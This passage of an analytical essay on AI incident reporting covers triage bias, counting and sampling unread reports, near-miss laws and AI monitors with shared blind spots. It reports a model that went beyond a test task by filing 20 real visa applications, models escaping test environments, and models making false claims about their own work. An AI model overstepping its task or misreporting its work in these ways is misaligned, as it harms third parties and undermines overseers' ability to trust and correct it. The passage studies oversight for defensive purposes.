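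The suspicious group was right to adjust, but perhaps did not adjust enough. If the longest of the five sticks is 6 inches, and every whole number of inches is equally likely for each stick, the chance that the average is above 5 is about 3%. If the contestant had picked the 6-inch stick at random, the chance would be 54%. Participants may not have been certain that a contestant would always show the longest stick.

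In AI, a reader with the same suspicion might lose confidence in a model if its developer's best evidence was that it passed an easy test that most unsound models also pass. But the suspicion depends on seeing the developer as an advocate. A triage team can make a record one-sided without trying to persuade anyone, and readers who correctly believe that the team is honest may see no reason to ask about missing reports. Readers who wrongly suspect a motive can instead mistake lost reports of passes for hidden failures.

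In the experiment, Barnett and colleagues measured people's expectations instead of assigning them, so the suspicious participants may have differed in other ways, such as how hard they tried.

### Making too much of a weak report

Readers who do see a minor failure may overreact to it, since people tend to overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong or numerous ones. In an experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, participants who could buy signals bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

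How a developer presents the 98 failures from the hard tests could therefore affect what readers conclude. Together, the failures favour unsoundness by about 4,200 to 1. The paper's fitted curve predicts that a reader who judged each failure separately and combined the results would reach odds of more than 500,000 to 1, while a reader who treated all 98 as one strong signal would reach only about 80 to 1. Both predictions are rough, because people's weak reaction to quantity would lower the 500,000 to 1 figure, and the 80 to 1 figure applies the curve to a far stronger signal than most experiments use. Still, a few vivid minor failures might alarm readers more than they should, while a large total might not alarm them enough.

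The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Augenblick and colleagues examined over 5 million transactions in a sports betting market and over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much far from the outcome, when a day's news is usually weak evidence about the final result, and tended to move too little close to the outcome, when news is more informative. Traders with money at stake apparently make the same mistake, although a market price may not represent what a typical trader believes.

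### From students to auditors

Brenner and colleagues tested students, Barnett and colleagues recruited participants through an online platform, and Enke's participants came to a university laboratory. None of these experiments tested professional auditors or language models used as reviewers, so the error in a real audit could be much larger or smaller.

Professionals may do better. In Enke's experiment, people with better school grades neglected the missing numbers less. Augenblick and colleagues found that people misjudged signals less as they gained experience with the task. Auditors also have more time than Enke's participants, who spent an average of 48 seconds on each task. However, participants who took longer did only slightly better. If the extra time caused the improvement, a typical person who ignored the missing numbers would need about four more minutes per task to allow for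 them fully.

Participants who saw the filtered numbers made the mistake even though their earnings depended on their estimates. They could expect to earn €6.33, compared with €10.32 in the control group. They also had an easier task than an auditor because they knew exactly how many numbers were missing and why.

Professionals sometimes notice a gap in the record because they have seen something it doesn't include, as the surgeon Kwazneski did after his stapler locked up. An auditor who has never seen the model fail has no such experience to alert them to missing reports.

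Like people, a language model that reviews a safety record might forget about missing reports because it works from the text in front of it. It might respond to a hint more or less reliably than a person would. Researchers could easily adapt Enke's task for both people and models by replacing the numbers with test results and telling the reviewers how the developer chose which results to show.

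## Ways to keep weak signals in the record

Readers often forget about missing reports, so it would be better if fewer went missing. A developer that can't read every minor report can still count them all, read a few at random, and tell outsiders how its triage works.

### Counting reports in batches

Suppose a sound model typically produces 100 minor failures in 10,000 sessions, and an unsound one produces 130. A single failure favours unsoundness by a ratio of 1.3, and a session without a failure favours soundness by a ratio of only 1.003. A filter with a threshold of 1.5 would drop both.

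The total is much stronger evidence. If failures are independent, a count of n has this likelihood ratio in favour of unsoundness:

likelihood ratio = 1.3^n × e^(−30)

The first factor comes from the failures. The second comes from the sessions in which nothing went wrong, and the 30 is the difference between the two expected totals. A count of 130 therefore favours unsoundness by about 61 to 1, while a count of 100 favours soundness by about 43 to 1. The team has to record the number of sessions as well as the failures, because someone who had only a list of 130 failures and multiplied the ratios for each would get about 650 trillion to 1 instead of 61 to 1.

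Compte shows that large enough batches can make an irregular problem regular. The person in the theory waits for many signals and then judges them together. Evidence from an unsound model favours unsoundness on average, but chance usually hides this in a small batch. On the logarithmic scale, 100 sessions with an unsound model add up to an average of 0.04 towards unsoundness, with a typical chance variation of 0.30. With 10,000 sessions, the average is 100 times as large, at about 4.1, but the variation is only 10 times as large, at about 3.0.

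| Sessions in a batch | Batches that favour soundness, if sound | Batches that favour unsoundness, if unsound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 100 | 74% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 70% | 65% |
| 10,000 | 92% | 92% |

With 1,000 sessions, the problem already appears regularly. Even the filter barely distorts the record with 10,000 sessions, because a threshold of 1.5 would drop only the batches with 113, 114 or 115 failures.

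Software can do the counting, so it takes almost no reading time. The main drawback is the wait for enough sessions. A popular chatbot might reach 10,000 in minutes, but a specialised test may never have that many. A count also doesn't show what went wrong, so it can't replace reading.

Duplicates are a bigger problem. If 31 of the 130 reports describe the same bug, there were only 100 separate failures, and the evidence favours soundness by 43 to 1 instead of unsoundness by 61 to 1. If every failure produced five reports, the 130 reports would represent 26 failures and favour unsoundness by only 2.3 to 1. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many as an unsolved question. An auditor should count every occurrence of a bug to measure how much harm it did, but count the bug once, or nearly so,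 to judge whether the model is sound. A developer could publish both numbers.

Failures can also be correlated without being copies. Users might bring harder tasks in some weeks than in others, so the failure rate of any model might vary by about 15% from week to week. A count of 130 in one week would then favour unsoundness by only about 3 to 1. More sessions from the same week would hardly help, since 1,300 failures in 100,000 sessions would favour it by about 5 to 1. Ten weeks with 130 failures each would favour it by over 100,000 to 1, provided the weeks varied independently.

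The team also has to decide how finely to divide the count. Suppose it uses 20 categories with 5 expected failures in each. If an unsound model's extra 30 failures are spread evenly, each category will have 6 or 7, and a reviewer who checks the categories one at a time will probably see nothing unusual. If all 30 are in one category, it will have 35 instead of 5. A reviewer could hardly miss that increase in the category count, but it would be less obvious in the total. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reports about AI agents, recommends categories fine enough to capture relevant differences but coarse enough that each contains enough reports. It also warns that privacy protections which add random noise to published figures can hide the rarest combinations.

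The criteria from Gomez and colleagues let reviewers group incidents that share a cause within a set period and rate the severity of the whole group. Incidents that seem minor individually can then qualify for escalation. The Grok deepfakes and the psychological effects of chatbots qualified only because they were grouped.

For harms that never stop, Gomez and colleagues propose an alarm that goes off when the rate rises abnormally, like those banks use for fraud losses. In the example, an alarm set at 130 failures per batch would go off for about half of an unsound model's batches and roughly 1 in 400 of a sound model's. But setting the alarm requires a baseline, which is 100 in this case. If the developer takes the baseline from the model's own first month, a model that was unsound from the start will have a baseline of 130 and may seem steady. Gomez and colleagues want agreed categories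 of harm and continuous monitoring to come first, because developers will otherwise set their own baselines.

### Reading a random sample of the dropped reports

If 5% of the dropped reports matter, the chance that 60 randomly chosen ones include at least one that matters is:

1 − 0.95^60 = 95.4%

The imagined team has time to read 50 reports a week, so an extra 60 would more than double its work. It could instead give 10 of its 50 places to randomly chosen reports and reach 60 in six weeks. Each week it would then skip the 10 least severe of its top 50, which seems worthwhile if the severity ratings near the cut-off are unreliable.

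The team can also use the sample to estimate how many important reports it dropped. Each sampled report counts as 1 divided by its chance of selection, so if the team reads 60 of 950 dropped reports, each counts as about 16. If 6 of the 60 are important, the estimate is that 95 of the 950 are. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 35 to 195, but the team would have no estimate without the sample.

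The weights matter most when the team samples some kinds of report more heavily than others. Suppose the team dropped 150 reports about coding agents and 800 about chat, and it reads 30 of each.

| Kind of report | Dropped | Read | Each one stands for | Found to matter | Estimated total that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 150 | 30 | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| Chat | 800 | 30 | 26.7 | 3 | 80 |

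The estimate is 110. Someone who ignored the weights would see that 9 of the 60 mattered, apply that 15% to all 950 and get about 143.

Reading a sample of the unread reports can recover evidence that counting them can't. In the earlier example, the number of reports is the same whether the model is sound or unsound, but half of the unread ones are the model's fault if it is sound and 60% are if it is unsound. Reading 60 of them would typically favour the correct conclusion by a little over 3 to 1. Reaching 100 to 1 would take about 230 reports, or 23 weeks at 10 a week. This is slow, but the results accumulate as long as the model doesn't change.

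Rare failures are harder to find by sampling. If only 1% of the dropped reports matter, the team needs to read 299 at random for a 95% chance of finding at least one. For much rarer failures, it needs a targeted search like Anthropic's.

Reweighting works because the team chose each report's chance of selection. Nobody sets these chances for a public incident database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four steps before an incident enters a database: somebody detects the harm, recognises that AI caused it, and reports it, and then the database picks up the report. Sudden, dramatic harm to an articulate English speaker is much more likely to get through these steps than harm from a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

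An analyst could give more weight to recorded cases of underreported harms, but the estimate would be mostly a guess if one case might stand for 100 or for 10,000. Weighting also can't correct for a kind of harm that never enters the database. Similarly, a sample of a company's triage queue can't include failures that nobody reported.

A developer also has to keep the dropped reports long enough to sample them. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logs of user data raise privacy concerns, so a developer may have good reason to delete them. It could draw the sample first and delete the rest. Ideally, someone other than the triage team would choose the sample, since the team could avoid embarrassing reports without meaning to. California may soon have suitable people, because its governor has ordered state agencies to speed up work under two new laws, one on independent organisations that assess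 AI systems and one that creates a state register of AI auditors.

### Publishing the count and the rule

An auditor who knows the report count and the filter can treat a failure's absence from the record as evidence. To make this possible, a developer would have to publish at least the number of sessions, the number of reports before and after it removed duplicates, the number its staff read, and the rule for choosing which to read, all of which take very little time to publish.

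A line in the main results table for "950 reports received and not read" would probably be better than a description of triage in an appendix, because Enke's participants did well when the computer showed a typical value in place of each missing number. Nobody has tested this on readers of system cards.

Publishing a count gives the developer a reason to keep it low. The developer could do this by fixing the model, but also by hiding the button for reporting problems. An auditor should be suspicious if reports fall much faster than usage and nothing else improves. Publishing the triage rule could also show attackers which kinds of misuse go unread when users report them. Reading a random sample of reports reduces this risk, since even a report with the lowest rating might be read.

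The developer should also log every change to the rule. Suppose it raises the severity cut-off in March, and monthly entries in the record fall from 40 to 15. An auditor could tell from the log that the February and March counts aren't comparable, but couldn't tell whether the model had improved. If the team also applied the old rule in March and found that it would have let in 38 reports, the auditor could see that almost all of the fall came from the new rule. Running both rules for a month requires the team to rate the reports twice, but not to read them all.

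Categories cause a similar problem. Sidhu and colleagues observe that a classification based on pre-transformer technology would now put most incidents under "other" (transformers are the design behind current language models). They also observe that constantly revising the categories makes it hard to compare one year with another. A developer that kept the original reports could sort them again under the new categories.

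Regulators could publish counts as well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which rates countries on AI governance, considers whether each has published official records of how it received or handled specific AI incidents since 2024. California's yearly summaries, which start in 2027, could include how many reports officials received and how many they followed up on.

### Near-miss reports and lower legal thresholds

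Most incidents that a developer or regulator could learn from are likely to be harmless. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. They also cite an estimate of up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Sidhu and colleagues find that mature high-risk industries watch for near misses systematically, but that no widely adopted system does this for AI.

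*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a recent case that such a system could collect. Anthropic was testing a model on filling in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. The case would score close to zero on harm alone, but it is far more useful as evidence about whether the model stays within its task.

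Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. In October 2026, the White House's new AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put an official in charge of designing a way to do so. But the incident-handling practices that three federal agencies published soon afterwards are voluntary.

Voluntary schemes depend on companies wanting to join. American railways set up a near-miss scheme modelled on the aviation one and also run by NASA. According to Wei and Heim, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim suspect AI developers might be equally reluctant because they compete so closely. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory reporting because developers see most hazards first and have the least reason to report them.

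A lower legal threshold would also make a year without a report more informative. In the earlier example of a high threshold, such a year favoured soundness by only 1.02 to 1. Suppose the law covered near misses, and that an unsound model caused 3 a year on average and a sound one 0.5. A year without a report would then favour soundness by about 12 to 1, or by 3.5 to 1 if developers noticed and reported only half of their near misses.

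The main objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. Wei and Heim warn against thresholds so low that they inundate a system with reports of doubtful use. How serious this is depends on the threshold. In OpenAI's check of its staff's coding tasks, a duty to report everything at level 3 or above would have produced 34 reports, while a duty starting at level 1 would have produced about 7,400. The Governor of California's office refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. If an office couldn't handle dozens of reports, the cause would be too few staff rather than too low a threshold.

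A regulator could avoid a flood of reports by naming a few kinds of event that developers must always report. Countries must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose the same treatment for three kinds of AI event: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of the developer's control. For other events, the regulator could ask for quarterly totals by category, which would preserve most of the evidence in the counts without anyone having to read thousands of reports.

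Exemptions from reporting laws need careful wording. Wei and Heim describe research on American state laws about data breaches, some of which exempted encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report breaches even when thieves had taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. A law that exempted AI failures "in a test environment" could similarly lead companies not to report a model that broke out of a test, since in one sense the failure happened during the test.

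Several proposals combine different reporting channels. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports for incidents the law doesn't cover, and an accessible channel for the public. CSET found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reporting had left incidents out of the record and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to European aviation, which has both mandatory and voluntary schemes, removes names from reports, and doesn't punish honest mistakes.

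Even a well-designed reporting duty works only if somebody follows up. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* observes that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements. OpenAI notified the European authorities about the Hugging Face incident, but European rules don't require an independent investigation. A reporting duty on developers also does little about open models that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, want independent reporting for these models, partly because researchers at the University of Toronto showed that they could power a self-spreading computer worm.

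### Letting AI models do the reading

If an AI model can read all 1,000 reports in a week, the team no longer has to drop 950 of them unread. Developers already use automated monitors, but Sidhu and colleagues point out that more monitoring produces more alerts, which people have to check. Unless the model also does some of that checking, the team will have a backlog of unchecked alerts instead of unread reports.

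An AI reader doesn't need to be very accurate to produce a useful count, as long as the team knows how often it is wrong. The correction is:

true share of faults = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real faults it catches − false-alarm rate)

If the reader flags 300 of 1,000 reports, catches 80% of real faults and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, the true number of faults is about 333. To find those two rates, people have to check samples of both the flagged and the rejected reports, and repeat the check whenever the reader changes. If a new version caught 90% of faults, it would flag 333 reports instead of 300, and an auditor who didn't know about the change might think the model had become worse.

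The correction fails if the AI reader catches some kinds of fault much less often than others. The unsound model in the earlier example produces 130 minor failures per 10,000 sessions instead of 100. Suppose the extra 30 are all of one kind, such as false statements about work the model has done, and the reader accepts them all as true. The count will then be about 100 whether the model is sound or unsound, so it will be no evidence either way. The reader's blind spot filters the record as a severity cut-off would, but the developer can't disclose it because nobody knows it is there.

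Using several AI readers helps only if they make different mistakes. If three readers each miss 20% of important reports independently, only 0.8% get past all three. If half of each reader's misses come from a blind spot they share, about 10% do. Models from the same developer, or models trained on similar data, may well share blind spots. The risk seems greatest when the reader is closely related to the model it is judging, because both may be wrong in the same way about what counts as a failure.

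Human reports help keep weak signals from being lost. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were problems with running services, so the figure may be different for unsafe behaviour, but it suggests that a developer should keep its user-report channel even if it has good monitors. People can also check a random sample of the reports that the AI rejected. If they read 60 and find nothing important, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of rejected reports that are important. Up to 47 of 950 rejected reports could still be important, but if a fifth of them were, the sample would almost certainly have included at least one.

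### Trusting the record less when mistakes cost more

If an auditor has to decide about a model before its developer adopts any of these remedies, Compte's argument for giving a favourable record less weight when the stakes are high would apply.

The table shows how the stakes affect an auditor's total loss from mistakes on 100 models, half of them sound. Holding back a sound model counts as a loss of 1 unit. The auditor starts at even odds, uses the five-rung counter, multiplies the odds by 3 for each step, and releases a model if the odds of soundness are higher than the loss, in units, from releasing an unsound one. In the regular problem, 80% of the evidence points to the truth whether or not the model is sound. In the irregular problem, 80% of the evidence favours soundness if the model is sound, and 60% does if it is not.

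| Cost of releasing an unsound model | Trusts the counter, regular problem | Trusts the counter, irregular problem | Ignores the counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 51 | 50 |
| 8 | 14 | 166 | 50 |

When releasing an unsound model counts as a loss of 1.5, trusting the counter reduces losses by 46 units in the regular problem and increases them by only 1 in the irregular one, so it is worthwhile if just over 2% of problems are regular. When the loss is 8, trusting the counter reduces losses by 36 units in the regular problem but increases them by 116 in the irregular one, so more than 76% of problems would have to be regular. An auditor who doubted that so many were regular could multiply the odds by 2 per step instead of 3. The odds would then never rise above 4 to 1, and the auditor would never release a model based on the counter.

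This takes no review time, but it keeps all 50 sound models unreleased. It also gives developers a reason to adopt the other remedies, if auditors give more weight to records with known counts and sampled rejects.

The argument assumes that the prior isn't already high enough to justify release. An auditor who starts out 95% confident that the model is sound has odds of 19 to 1. If release requires odds above 8 to 1, this auditor would release the model without looking at the record, and trusting the record less can be reckless. If the counter is on its lowest rung, two steps down, and each step divides the odds by 3, they fall to 2.1 to 1 and the auditor holds the model back. If each step divides them by only 1.5, they fall to 8.4 to 1 and the auditor releases it. In the irregular problem, the lowest rung is about 26 times as likely if the model is unsound, so the odds should be below even.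 High stakes are a reason to discount a favourable record from an unknown filter, but not an unfavourable record that got past a filter known to favour the model.
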